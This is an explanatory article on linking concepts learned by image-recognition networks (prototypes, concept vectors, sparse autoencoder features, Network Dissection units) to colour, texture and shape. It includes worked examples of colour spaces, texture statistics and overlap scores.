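# Linking learned visual concepts to colour, texture and shape

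## Visual concepts inside image models

An image-recognition network is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label, such as the species of a bird. It learns a very large set of numbers from labelled examples, but none of these numbers has a name. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make such programs understandable to people, therefore search the network for *concepts*, which are units of explanation that stand for something a person can recognise, such as a beak or a striped surface. A concept usually comes with pictures that activate it, but people can seldom tell from these pictures whether the colour, texture or shape matters. These low-level image properties are called *aspects*, and several families of methods try to link a given concept to one or more of them.

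### From pixels to a class score

A colour photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, for the strengths of red, green and blue. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. These pass through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers, called *activations*, from the previous layer's output. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, write this process as ŷ = g(f(x)). A feature extractor f turns the image x into activations, and a classifier head g turns the activations into a prediction ŷ. The head often just multiplies activations by learned weights, adds up the products to get one score per class, and rescales the scores into probabilities.

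Most methods for finding concepts were developed for *convolutional* networks. A convolutional layer slides small filters over its input. At each position, a filter multiplies a small window of numbers by learned weights and adds up the results. Negative sums are usually set to zero. Each filter therefore produces a map of activations, called a *channel*, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Later layers move their filters in larger steps, which makes the maps smaller, and they have more channels. The bird classifiers discussed below turn a 224-pixel photograph into a 7 by 7 grid with at least 128 channels.

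The *receptive field* of an activation is the region of the image that can affect it. For a network with a single path from input to output, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give its width as

$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i,$$

where $k_l$ is the width of the filters in layer $l$ and $s_l$ the step by which they move. Three layers of 3-wide filters, the first moving two pixels at a time and the others one, give 1 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 11 pixels. In real networks the number gets large quickly. The table published with their *receptive field* software puts it at 483 pixels for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, which is more than twice the width of a 224-pixel image. On paper, then, every cell of the final grid depends on the entire picture. In practice the influence piles up near the middle: Luo,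 Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that it follows a bell curve and fills only a fraction of the theoretical field. So when someone draws a box around "the patch" that a concept responds to, the box is an estimate, and some of the response may come from outside it.

A *vision transformer* instead cuts the image into squares (a 224-pixel image gives 256 squares at 14 pixels each) and turns each square into a list of activations. It then repeatedly mixes these lists by *self-attention*, in which the network uses the content of the squares to compute how much each one should draw on every other. Any square can draw on any other from the first layer on, so the receptive field doesn't narrow down which part of the image a neuron responds to. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and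 colleagues, 2024) points out that this breaks the direct link between a neuron and a place in the image, a link that nearly all methods for locating a concept within a picture depend on.

### Four forms of concept

The simplest candidate for a concept is a single neuron or, in a convolutional network, a whole channel. To find out what it responds to, researchers run a *probe dataset*, a collection of labelled images separate from the training set, through the network and note which image regions activate it most. If those regions coincide with areas that annotators marked "striped", researchers give it that label. But some neurons respond to several unrelated things. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, connect this to *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has neurons by giving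 each feature its own direction across many neurons.

A layer's activations for one image define a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A *concept vector* is a direction in that space along which the concept becomes more strongly present. In the best-known method, TCAV, a user supplies images that show the concept and images that do not, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations. The classifier's weights *w* form the concept vector, and the product *w·a* scores a new image with activations *a* for the concept. The separate TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which moving the activations slightly along the vector raises the model's score for that class.

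A *prototype* is a stored training patch that a classifier compares with parts of a new image. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) built ProtoPNet, a network based on this comparison, and trained it on photographs of 200 bird species, with ten prototypes per species. Each prototype is a list of activations, as long as the list in one cell of the network's final grid. The network finds the cell closest to the prototype and converts the squared distance between them, *d*, into a similarity, log((*d* + 1)/(*d* + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Each class score is a weighted sum of all the similarities. One photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 against a prototype from that species' head and 1.447 against one from the head of a Brewer's sparrow.

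Training first pulls the cells of each image towards some prototype of the right species and pushes them away from prototypes of other species. It then replaces every prototype with the nearest cell from a training image of the same species, so each prototype has a picture. The model uses the prototype's list of activations for the comparison, and the picture only shows where that list came from.

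Other methods discover concepts without anyone naming them in advance. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduces ACE, an algorithm that takes about 50 images of one class and cuts each into segments at three resolutions to capture textures, parts and whole objects. ACE passes every segment through the network, groups segments with similar activations, removes outliers and ranks the remaining clusters by TCAV score. The clusters make sense to people. When asked to pick the odd one out of six images, 30 participants were right 99% of the time on ACE's clusters and 97% on hand-labelled concepts.

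ACE's method may bias the concepts it finds. It stretches each segment to the network's input size without keeping its proportions, which distorts outlines. The user also has to choose a layer, and earlier layers are better at grouping segments by colour and texture, while later ones are better at grouping them by object. ACE also assigns each segment to only one cluster.

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023), a successor to ACE, removes that last restriction. It takes crops of images instead of cut-out segments and collects their activations in a matrix **A**, one row per crop. It then approximates **A** as **UW**ᵀ, where **U** and **W** are smaller matrices with no negative entries. The columns of **W** are concept vectors, and the entries of **U** give the amount of each concept in each crop. In one example, a network labelled an astronaut on the Moon a shovel, and CRAFT traced the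 error to the concepts "dirt", which is common in pictures of the class "shovel", and "ski pants", which people typically wear to clear snow from a driveway. When a concept seems to mix several things, CRAFT factorises again at an earlier layer, where the network has not yet combined them.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features out of a long list. For activations *e* it computes

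$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}(e - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat e = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre},$$

where σ is a nonlinear function that sets many of the entries to zero. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat e$ resemble *e* while keeping most of *z* at zero, and *z* usually has more entries than *e*. Each entry of *z* is a candidate concept, with its own direction in the matching column of $W_{dec}$.

Sparse autoencoders are not trained specifically to find features that are meaningful to people. Chiaburu and colleagues trained 27 of them on vision transformers, and each reconstruction accounted for at least 89% of the variance in the activations. They then used a language model to infer what a feature represented from captions of image patches, and to predict the feature's activations from that interpretation. The average correlation between predicted and true activations never exceeded 0.43, though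 this may be partly due to the captions.

A feature can also be broader or narrower than the intended concept. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "striped belly" that splits into one feature for stripes and another for bellies. This split is useful for studying texture, but it cannot be relied on.

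### Why example images leave the meaning open

Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, trained their own ProtoPNet, and one of its prototypes shows a red webbed foot. The prototype could be responding to at least three features of the patch: hue, shape or texture. If it responds to hue, a bird with thin red toes should score high. If it responds to shape, a duck with grey feet should score high. If it responds to texture, wrinkled skin should be enough, without the red colour or the webbing. When the researchers altered the images, they found that hue mattered most and shape mattered little. A person who sees the patch would probably guess, wrongly, that the prototype responds to web-footed birds, since human judgements of similarity lean towards shape.

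One remedy is to show more examples. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) attaches several training patches to each prototype, because a single patch leaves people asking "is it comparing the color or the shape?" If all the patches share a shade of blue and little else, colour is the natural interpretation. But this works only if the dataset is varied enough. If most of the red feet in a collection are also webbed, a dozen examples will show red webbed feet and be as ambiguous as one. Colour and shape are then *entangled* in the data, and to separate them someone has to change one while holding the other fixed.

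### Four questions about a concept and an aspect

Suppose a researcher announces that the foot prototype "is about redness". The claim could be an answer to any of four questions:

- Overlap: does the prototype score high on the patches that people have labelled red?
- Information: can one work out from the network's activations whether the foot is red?
- Sensitivity: does the prototype's score change when the foot changes colour and everything else stays the same?
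- Reliance: does the classifier name fewer birds correctly once redness is weakened or gone?

Overlap and information are associations, so a researcher can study both on a fixed collection of images. To study sensitivity and reliance, the researcher has to intervene by altering the image, then compare the results.

Overlap with labels can mislead because labelled properties occur together in photographs. Klotz and colleagues tested this by matching the features of sparse autoencoders to attributes that annotators had recorded for bird photographs. They then used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, such as a plain and a striped belly, and checked whether the matched features switched on or off as expected. On birds, the label match and the response to edits mostly rose and fell together. In one common type of autoencoder, however, longer lists of features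 kept improving the label match while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. On everyday scenes, where the edit removed a whole object, the correlation between the two measures was near zero or negative, depending on the matching method.

*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) proves that a property can be readable from a network's activations without affecting the network's output. For example, the activations might have one number for the hue of the foot and another for its outline, while the head gives the hue a weight of zero. A *probe*, a small model trained to predict a property from activations, could then predict the hue perfectly, but recolouring the foot would never change the predicted species. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, find that this also happens in practice, in both brains and networks,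 and recommend removing or changing the information to see whether later computations change.

A probe trained to detect red feet might be detecting the species instead. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of networks that control robots, therefore distinguishes "weak" from "strong" decodability. Decodability is weak if a probe succeeds on familiar inputs, and strong if the same probe, without retraining, succeeds on inputs altered in the relevant respect. A probe's failure doesn't prove that the network lacks the information, because a more flexible probe might have succeeded.

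A classifier cannot use information that its activations do not carry, so the inference in the other direction is sounder. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, on pictures in which different cues point to different objects. When one model, Gemma-4-12B, was told to go by the text printed over a picture, its share of text-based answers rose from 6.6% to 98.7%. When it was told to go by the object in the red colour channel, the share of answers based on that object went from 29.1% to 27.9%. Several of the cues for which instructions had little effect could be recovered only weakly by probes from the activations that encode the image, which would explain at least part of the failure.

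A prototype's sensitivity to a property such as colour can differ from the classifier's reliance on it, because the classifier adds up evidence from many prototypes (2,000 in a ProtoPNet for 200 species). Recolouring a foot might halve the foot prototype's score without changing the predicted species, because the beak and wing prototypes still support that species. Conversely, one prototype's insensitivity to hue is no evidence that the whole classifier can do without colour.

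Evidence that a network relies on a concept also does not show which aspect of the concept it uses. When Ghorbani and colleagues removed the five most important concepts from images that the network had classified correctly, it misclassified more than 80% of them. For the class "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball, and 48 of the 50 training images that the researchers inspected contained a jersey. The importance score does not show whether the network depends on the jerseys' colours, fabric or cut.

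## What counts as colour, texture and shape

To test whether the foot prototype responds to redness, wrinkled skin or the outline of the web, researchers first have to decide how to measure each one. Colour is the easiest to measure because every pixel already consists of three colour values. Texture has several formulas, which measure different properties. For shape, researchers have to choose between outlines, inner contours and depth.

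### Colour

*Hue* is a colour's position on a circle that runs from red through yellow, green and blue and back to red. *Saturation* is the colour's distance from grey. HSV, a common colour system, calculates both from a pixel's red (*R*), green (*G*) and blue (*B*) values. If *M* is the largest of these values and *m* the smallest, saturation is (*M* − *m*)/*M*. When red is the largest, hue is 60° × (*G* − *B*)/(*M* − *m*), and similar formulas apply when green or blue is the largest.

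A pixel on the red foot might have the values 200, 60 and 40, which give a saturation of 0.8 and a hue of 7.5°. If a shadow halves all three values, the saturation and hue stay the same. A pink pixel with the values 240, 170 and 160 has the same hue but a saturation of 0.33. A grey pixel has no hue, since *M* equals *m*. In a nearly grey pixel, a tiny error can shift the hue by 180°, so the measured hue of a duck's grey foot is mostly noise.

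*Opponent* axes describe a colour by how red or green, how yellow or blue, and how light or dark it is. Human colour vision makes roughly these comparisons, which is why nobody can picture a reddish green. One version is

$$O_1 = \frac{R-G}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad O_2 = \frac{R+G-2B}{\sqrt 6}, \qquad O_3 = \frac{R+G+B}{\sqrt 3}.$$

The foot pixel has values of 99 on the red–green axis, 73 on the yellow–blue axis and 173 for lightness. The shadow halves all three, so it counts as a colour change if colour is measured on the opponent axes, but not if it is measured by hue and saturation.

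People who label images use words instead. In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay proposed that languages draw their basic colour words from eleven categories, which English calls black, white, grey, red, green, yellow, blue, brown, orange, pink and purple. These names don't correspond one-to-one with hues. An orange pixel (240, 120, 0) and a brown one (96, 48, 0) have the same hue and saturation and differ only in brightness. A neuron that responds to brown things but not to orange ones therefore can't be responding to hue alone.

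*Colour contrast* is the difference between the colours of two neighbouring regions, for example the distance between their colour values. It describes a relation between two places in an image, which makes it similar to shape.

### Texture from pairs of grey levels

Haralick, Shanmugam and Dinstein (1973), in *Textural features for image classification*, measured texture by counting which shades of grey occur next to each other. They tried the method on microscope pictures of sandstone, aerial photographs and satellite images. Hall-Beyer (2017), in *GLCM Texture*, explains it with an image of 16 pixels and four grey levels. With light and dark swapped, so that 0 is black and 3 is white, that image is:

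$$\begin{pmatrix}3&3&2&2\\3&3&2&2\\3&1&1&1\\1&1&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Pair every pixel with its neighbour to the right. This gives 12 pairs: 3 next to 3 twice, 3 next to 2 twice, 1 next to 1 three times, and so on. Then count every pair a second time in the opposite order, so that left and right no longer matter. The 24 counts fill a table, the *grey-level co-occurrence matrix*, whose rows and columns stand for the levels 0 to 3:

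$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0&0\\1&6&0&1\\0&0&4&2\\0&1&2&4\end{pmatrix}$$

Dividing each entry by 24 turns it into a probability $P_{ij}$, the chance that a randomly chosen pair has levels $i$ and $j$. Haralick and his co-authors proposed 14 summaries of such a table. Studies of concepts often use these three:

$$\text{contrast} = \sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2P_{ij}, \qquad \text{angular second moment} = \sum_{i,j}P_{ij}^2,$$

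$$\text{correlation} = \sum_{i,j}\frac{(i-\mu)(j-\mu)P_{ij}}{\sigma^2},$$

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the grey levels in the table.

In the example, six of the 24 counts are for pairs that differ by one level and two are for pairs that differ by two. Contrast is therefore (6 × 1 + 2 × 4)/24 = 0.58. The angular second moment is the sum of the squared counts divided by 24², or 84/576 = 0.15. It reaches 1 when all pixels are identical and falls as more combinations of levels occur. Correlation is 431/599 = 0.72, so a pixel's grey level predicts its neighbour's fairly well. Contrast always equals 2σ²(1 − correlation), so any two of contrast, correlation and variance determine the third.

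The result also depends on which neighbour one picks. Kak (2016), in *Measuring Texture and Color in Images*, compares vertical stripes one pixel wide with a checkerboard, both made of the levels 0 and 5. When he pairs each pixel with the one diagonally below it, the stripes have a contrast of 25 and the checkerboard a contrast of 0, because diagonal squares on a checkerboard match. Pairing each pixel with its right-hand neighbour would give 25 for both. Most users average over several directions, which makes the measure more stable but gives vertical and horizontal stripes the same value.

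The table needs a single number per pixel, so this kind of texture leaves out hue. That suits fields where surface grain matters in its own right. For example, *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology* (Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller, 2018) computed the same three measures inside cell nuclei, to look for matching directions in a network that detects breast cancer.

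### Texture from pairs of channels

A *Gram matrix* does something similar with a network's activations. It records which channels of a layer are active in the same places. Write the layer's activations as a matrix *F* with one row per channel and one column per position in the grid. The entry for channels $i$ and $j$ is

$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}.$$

Suppose one channel responds to stripes and another to red, and the grid has only four positions. If the activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) in both channels, the entry for the pair is 2. If the red is instead in the other two positions, (0, 1, 0, 1), the entry is 0. If the stripes and the red both move to the first two positions, (1, 1, 0, 0), the entry is 2 again. The matrix therefore shows that the stripes are red, but not where they are.

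Leon Gatys, Alexander Ecker and Matthias Bethge used this in 2016 for *style transfer*, which repaints one picture in the style of another. Their program adjusts the pixels of an image until its activations resemble those of a "content" picture and its Gram matrices from several layers resemble those of a "style" picture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used the technique to make 1,280 images whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin.

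But the Gram matrix discards only each activation's position in the grid. Each activation still depends on a whole region of the image, and in later layers a channel may respond to something as structured as an eye. A style picture can therefore pass on small shapes as well as surface grain. It also passes on colour, because many channels respond to colour. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object to the cat-and-elephant images partly because the supposed texture still contains colours, contours and pieces of silhouettes.

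### Silhouette, contours and depth

Geirhos and colleagues define an object's *silhouette* as its bounding contour in two dimensions. They use "object shape" to mean all the contours that describe the object's three-dimensional form, including those inside the outline. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an iPod and a comic book. Both are rectangles, so their silhouettes are nearly the same, and one needs the contours of their parts to tell them apart.

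*Depth* is the distance from the camera to each point of the surface. A ball and a flat disc can have the same silhouette and no inner contours, but they differ in depth because the ball bulges towards the camera. The iPod and the comic book are the opposite case, since a depth map would show two almost flat slabs. Depth is also harder to get, because an ordinary photograph doesn't contain it. Researchers estimate it with another network, which has to infer it from shading, perspective and the surface pattern, so a "shape" image made in this way may partly depend on texture.

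### Three working definitions

Studies that compare colour, texture and shape have to define the boundaries between them. Burgert and colleagues separate fine surface detail from spatial arrangement, and Kim and colleagues separate what repeats from what doesn't. *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition* (Ge, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) instead splits each photograph into three new images, one for each aspect.

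| | Shape | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgert and colleagues | Spatial arrangement and contours, of whole objects or of parts | Repetitive patterns, rapid local variation, fine surface detail | Colour information regardless of layout or texture |
| Kim and colleagues | Structure that does not repeat, in the outline or in parts | A pattern that repeats within patches of various sizes | No definition |
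| Ge and colleagues | Estimated depth within the object's outline | Four grey patches from inside the object | The object's pixels after phase scrambling |

In practice, what counts as shape or texture for Burgert and colleagues depends largely on how they alter the images. To suppress shape, they cut the picture into tiles and shuffle them, using a 3 by 3 grid for global shape and a 6 by 6 grid for local shape. In a 224-pixel image, the tiles are about 75 and 37 pixels wide. A bird small enough to fit into one tile would keep its shape, so "global" and "local" depend on how large the object is in the frame. To suppress texture, they mainly use a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with its neighbours and gives more weight to those of similar colour, so strong edges survive better than under an ordinary blur.

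They checked these changes on 800 photographs. The filter cut a combined texture score to 0.52 of its original value and left a shape score at 0.80. Shuffling with the finer grid left the texture score at 1.00 and cut the shape score to 0.18. The check is useful but somewhat circular. The texture score combines local variance and high-frequency energy, which both rise with any abrupt change in brightness, such as the outline of a dark bird against a bright sky.

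For colour, they either convert the image to greyscale or shuffle the red, green and blue channels. Greyscale conversion sets saturation to zero. Shuffling changes hue but not saturation, so the foot pixel (200, 60, 40) might become (60, 200, 40), a vivid green. A concept that responds to strong colour of any hue would lose its score under greyscale conversion but keep it under shuffling.

Kim and colleagues define shape and texture and make separate pictures for each. For shape, they cut out the object, blur its interior and draw the remaining contours in white on black. For texture, they crop patches of four sizes from the object's interior, away from its edge, and rearrange them. Participants recognised 99% of the shape pictures and 87% of the texture pictures, so the definitions produce pictures that make sense to people. However, the researchers had picked 20 classes in which either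 shape or texture clearly dominates, such as hourglasses for shape and cheetahs for texture. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet removed all residual shape from texture.

Ge and colleagues make the texture image from four randomly chosen squares, each at least 99% inside the object, after converting the picture to grey. They make the colour image using *phase scrambling*. Any picture is a sum of waves, each with a strength and a phase, which determines where its crests lie. Scrambling the phases destroys the outlines but keeps the strength of every wave.

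Scrambling preserves the mean and variance of each channel but not the full distribution of colours, although Ge and colleagues describe that distribution as unchanged. For example, a picture in pure black and white comes out with many greys. Scrambling also preserves some texture. It keeps the strengths of the waves, which determine how similar pixels a given distance apart are, so Haralick's contrast and correlation hardly change, apart from effects at the borders.

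How much texture the "colour" image retains depends on the person or network processing it. *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures* (Laskar, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz, 2018) used phase scrambling to make noise images that match natural textures in the strength of each spatial frequency but lack their more complex statistics. In the network AlexNet, first-layer neurons responded about equally to the textures and the noise on average, while second-layer neurons responded more to the textures. The "colour" image may therefore retain much of what a first layer responds to in the original texture.

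### Stripes, honeycomb, spots and a strawberry

A zebra's stripes are texture under the definition of Burgert and colleagues, because they are a repetitive pattern. Ge and colleagues also use them as their example of texture, which separates a zebra from a horse, while shape separates a zebra from a car with zebra stripes. But the filter Burgert and colleagues use to remove texture can leave stripes visible. It averages over a neighbourhood about 12 pixels wide, so stripes 20 pixels wide keep their black and white centres. Shuffling the tiles breaks the stripes wherever they cross a tile's edge. If a stripe concept's score fell after shuffling but not after filtering, the test would classify it as shape.

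Kim and colleagues class honeycomb as a texture because a small piece of it looks much like a large piece. But each cell is a hexagon with definite sides, so anyone who measures shape by the sharpness and position of contours will also find a lot of shape in honeycomb. Because the cells are hollow, a good enough depth map would show the same pattern, and Ge and colleagues use the depth map only for shape.

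The definitions differ more sharply on spotted birds. A wood thrush has dozens of dark spots on its breast, which count as texture for Kim and colleagues because they repeat. The American tree sparrow has a single dark spot on a plain breast. Because this spot doesn't repeat, the same definition treats it as part of the bird's local shape, although it is only a patch of darker feathers. For Burgert and colleagues, it could be fine surface detail or part-level shape. In the method of Ge and colleagues, the spot might not show up in any of the three images, even though a birdwatcher would look for it first: it has no depth of its own, four random patches may miss it, and phase scrambling spreads it over the whole colour image.

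Kim and colleagues class a strawberry as a texture object because of its regular seeds. The procedure they describe has no greyscale step, so their patches would be red, and a network could recognise the strawberry's "texture" by its redness. Ge and colleagues avoid this by removing the colour from their patches. But the pale seeds stand out from the flesh partly because of their colour, so turning the patch grey removes some of the difference between them.

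### Where the boundaries move

Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region with stationary statistics, meaning that measurements give about the same values everywhere in the region. A single bottle isn't a texture by this definition because its neck differs from its base, but a picture crammed with bottles is, and the researchers used such pictures as the texture of the class "bottle". Whether bottles count as texture therefore depends on how many there are and how large they are relative to the picture.

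Hall-Beyer compares the area over which texture is measured to a fingertip. A surface feels rough when the gaps between its bumps are about as wide as the finger. Contrast and correlation, calculated from a co-occurrence matrix, similarly depend on the distance between the paired pixels. In an image of vertical stripes 20 pixels wide, with black as 0 and white as 1, only one in 20 pairs of horizontally adjacent pixels differs, so contrast is 0.05 and correlation is 0.90, as on a smooth surface. At a distance of 20 pixels, every pair differs, so contrast is 1 and correlation is −1. At 40 pixels, the pattern repeats and contrast returns to 0. A study that reports low contrast for a zebra's stripes may therefore have used too short a distance.

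A neuron responds only to the part of the image inside its receptive field. On this zebra, a field 11 pixels wide never covers more than one boundary between stripes, so a neuron with such a field can respond to an edge but not to the repetition. The field of a neuron in a later layer can cover the whole flank. Researchers looking for the concept "striped" may therefore find edges in an early layer and texture in a late layer of the same network, even with the same zebra.

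The boundary between colour and shape also moves, because colour contrast creates edges. A common formula for greyscale conversion, 0.299*R* + 0.587*G* + 0.114*B*, turns both the red foot pixel (200, 60, 40) and a grass-green pixel (40, 140, 48) into a grey of 100. If the foot were on grass of exactly this shade, the conversion would remove its outline along with its colour.

Such exact matches are rare, and in most photographs brightness also changes at an object's edge. Geirhos and colleagues found that people and networks recognised objects about as well in greyscale as in colour, but the objects stood against a white background, which favours a clear outline. A bird in foliage is more likely to lose some of its outline in greyscale. If the foot prototype's score drops after the conversion, the cause may be the missing red or a fainter contour around the toes. One has to compare the contour's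 strength before and after the conversion to find out which.

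## Matching concepts to labelled colours and textures

The simplest way to link a unit to a colour or texture is to measure how closely the areas where the unit is active in unaltered images overlap with areas labelled as having that colour or texture. This overlap shows only that the unit and the label are associated.

### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated this comparison. Its probe dataset, Broden, merges several annotated image collections and has labels for 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. It has no category for shapes. Most labels mark an exact area, but texture and scene labels cover a whole image. A program assigned the colour labels by giving every pixel one of the eleven basic colour names, so the average colour label occurs in 59,250 images, compared with 140 for the average texture label.

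The method scores each unit, here one channel of a convolutional layer, on how well it picks out the area of each label:

1. Run all the images through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and mark the pixels that reach the threshold. These pixels are the unit's mask, *M*.
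4. Compare the mask with the area *L* of each label by computing the *intersection over union*:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}.$$

5. Give the unit the label with the highest IoU, provided that it is above 0.04.

The sums run over all images that have at least one label of the same type. An IoU of 1 means the mask and the labelled area coincide, and 0 means they never overlap.

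Suppose the dataset consists of two photographs of 1,200 pixels each. The mask covers about 12 of the 2,400 pixels, say 10 in a picture of a red-footed duck and 2 in a street scene. Red covers 20 pixels of the duck picture, 6 of which are inside the mask, and 10 pixels of the street scene, all outside the mask. The intersection is 6, the union is (10 + 20 − 6) + (2 + 10) = 36, and the IoU for "red" is 0.17. The duck's legs cover 12 pixels, 8 of which are inside the mask. The street scene has no part labels, so only the duck picture counts towards the IoU for "leg", which is 8/(10 + 12 − 8) = 0.57. The unit is labelled a leg detector, although it also passed the cut-off for red.

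Such ties between labels are common, because one pixel can have several labels. Bau and colleagues give the example of a pixel that is "black", "leg" and "cat". Keeping only the best-scoring label hides the others, so a unit named "leg" might respond only to red legs. The method already computes a score for every label, so one can at least keep the full list. If "red" and "leg" both score well, the next step is to test the unit on red things that aren't legs and on legs that aren't red.

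### Why common colours score low

IoU puts colours at a disadvantage. The mask covers only about 0.5% of all pixels, so if a colour covers a larger share *p*, its IoU can't exceed 0.005/*p*, even for a unit that fires only on that colour. Each pixel has one of eleven colours, so a colour covers 9% of the pixels on average, and at that share its IoU can't exceed 0.055. A colour that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels can't reach 0.04, whereas a label that covers 0.5% could reach 1. A common colour's absence from the results is therefore weak evidence that no unit responds to it.

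Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, found that looser thresholds led to more units being labelled as colours and textures. Two units that had matched paintings and horses at the 0.5% threshold both became "brown". Zhou and colleagues prefer the strict threshold because it brings out what is specific to each unit. The units may well respond weakly to brown things in general, but part of the change comes from the larger masks that looser thresholds produce. If the mask covers 4% of the pixels, the highest possible IoU for an average colour rises to 0.44, and even a mask placed at random would have an IoU of about 0.03 with that colour.

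### What the units matched

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, a 2020 follow-up, applied the method to VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to recognise scenes. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer matched labels for 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Several units can share a label.

Zhou and colleagues checked the automatic labels against human judgement in AlexNet, an older network also trained on scenes. People looked at the image patches that activated each unit most and described what the patches had in common. Other people confirmed a description for 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer. Another group then judged both the human descriptions and the automatic labels without knowing which were which.

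| What people saw | Units | Human description accepted | Automatic label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 114 | 90% | 75% |
| Texture | 23 | 96% | 39% |
| Scene | 21 | 81% | 86% |
| Part | 16 | 88% | 75% |
| Colour | 12 | 100% | 67% |
| Material | 8 | 100% | 75% |

The method therefore does worst on textures, at least in this layer. Earlier layers have a larger share of colour and texture units. One likely reason for the poor result is that only images from a texture collection have texture labels. A zebra photographed for an object collection has no "striped" label, so a unit's response to that image doesn't count towards the unit's score for "striped".

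Zhou and colleagues also analysed a network trained to add colour to grey photographs. It had many texture detectors but almost no colour detectors. This is reassuring, since the network never receives colour and so has little chance to respond to it.

However, a colour can be fully present in a layer even if no single unit matches it. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random mixtures of them, using a rotation that later layers could exactly undo. The rotated activations carried exactly the same information, but the number of different labels matched by at least one unit fell by 80%. The drop is evidence that single units line up with nameable things more often than random directions do. It is also one reason to look for concept vectors instead of relying on single units.

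### Shapes without labels

The method can only give a unit a label that exists in the Broden dataset. People described one AlexNet unit as responding to "horizontal lines", while the method labelled it "crosswalk". They described another as responding to "windows", while the method labelled it "chequered", a texture. A GoogLeNet unit responded to both jets and white ellipsoids. Broden has a label for aeroplanes but none for ellipsoids, so the method can only identify the unit's response to jets.

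Shape still seems to matter to many units. Zhou and colleagues took a network trained on objects, retrained it on scenes and compared each unit's labels before and after. Of the 117 units whose labels changed, 47 got a new label similar to the old one in shape, 31 in texture, 18 in colour and 13 in type of object, while 8 followed no clear pattern. Shape was the most common link, yet it is the one aspect that Broden doesn't label. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses concepts outside its vocabulary, including some that are hard to name, such as the corner of a room, and they propose adding more labels. More labels would help with shapes that have names, such as ellipsoids, but less with contours that have none.

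### A colour index without labels

Colour can also be identified without colour names, because it is already in the pixels. In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) take up to 100 image patches that activate a neuron to at least 70% of its maximum and average them, giving more weight to patches with higher activations. The average shows any colour the patches have in common, but turns greyish if their colours differ.

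The *colour selectivity index* measures how far the average departs from grey. Each of its pixels is a point in the space of opponent colours, where the lightness axis is also called the intensity axis. Rafegas and colleagues find the direction *v* in which these points are most spread out, giving more weight to pixels on which the patches agree. They then compute the angle between *v* and the intensity axis *b*, in degrees, and divide it by 90:

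$$\alpha = \frac{1}{90}\arccos\left(\frac{b\cdot v}{\lVert b\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}\right).$$

An index of 0 means that the pixels differ mainly in brightness, and 1 means that they differ only in colour. If an average image contains only lighter and darker versions of the red foot pixel (200, 60, 40), its points lie on a line at 35° to the intensity axis, which gives an index of 0.39. If the image instead shows that red against the grass green (40, 140, 48), the angle is 77° and the index is 0.85. The index depends on the contrast between colours as well as on how red the foot is, so a neuron that responds to red alone can score lower than one that responds to a red–green edge.

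Rafegas and colleagues studied VGG-M, a network trained on ImageNet's photographs of objects, and classed about 40% of the neurons in its first layer as colour-selective, 30% in the second and around 20% in deeper layers. They conclude that colour is not an optional extra for object recognition. They also found that turning the test images grey raised the network's error rate from 27.5% to 51.1%. This second result concerns the whole network's reliance on colour, and some of the increase may come from the network's unfamiliarity with grey pictures.

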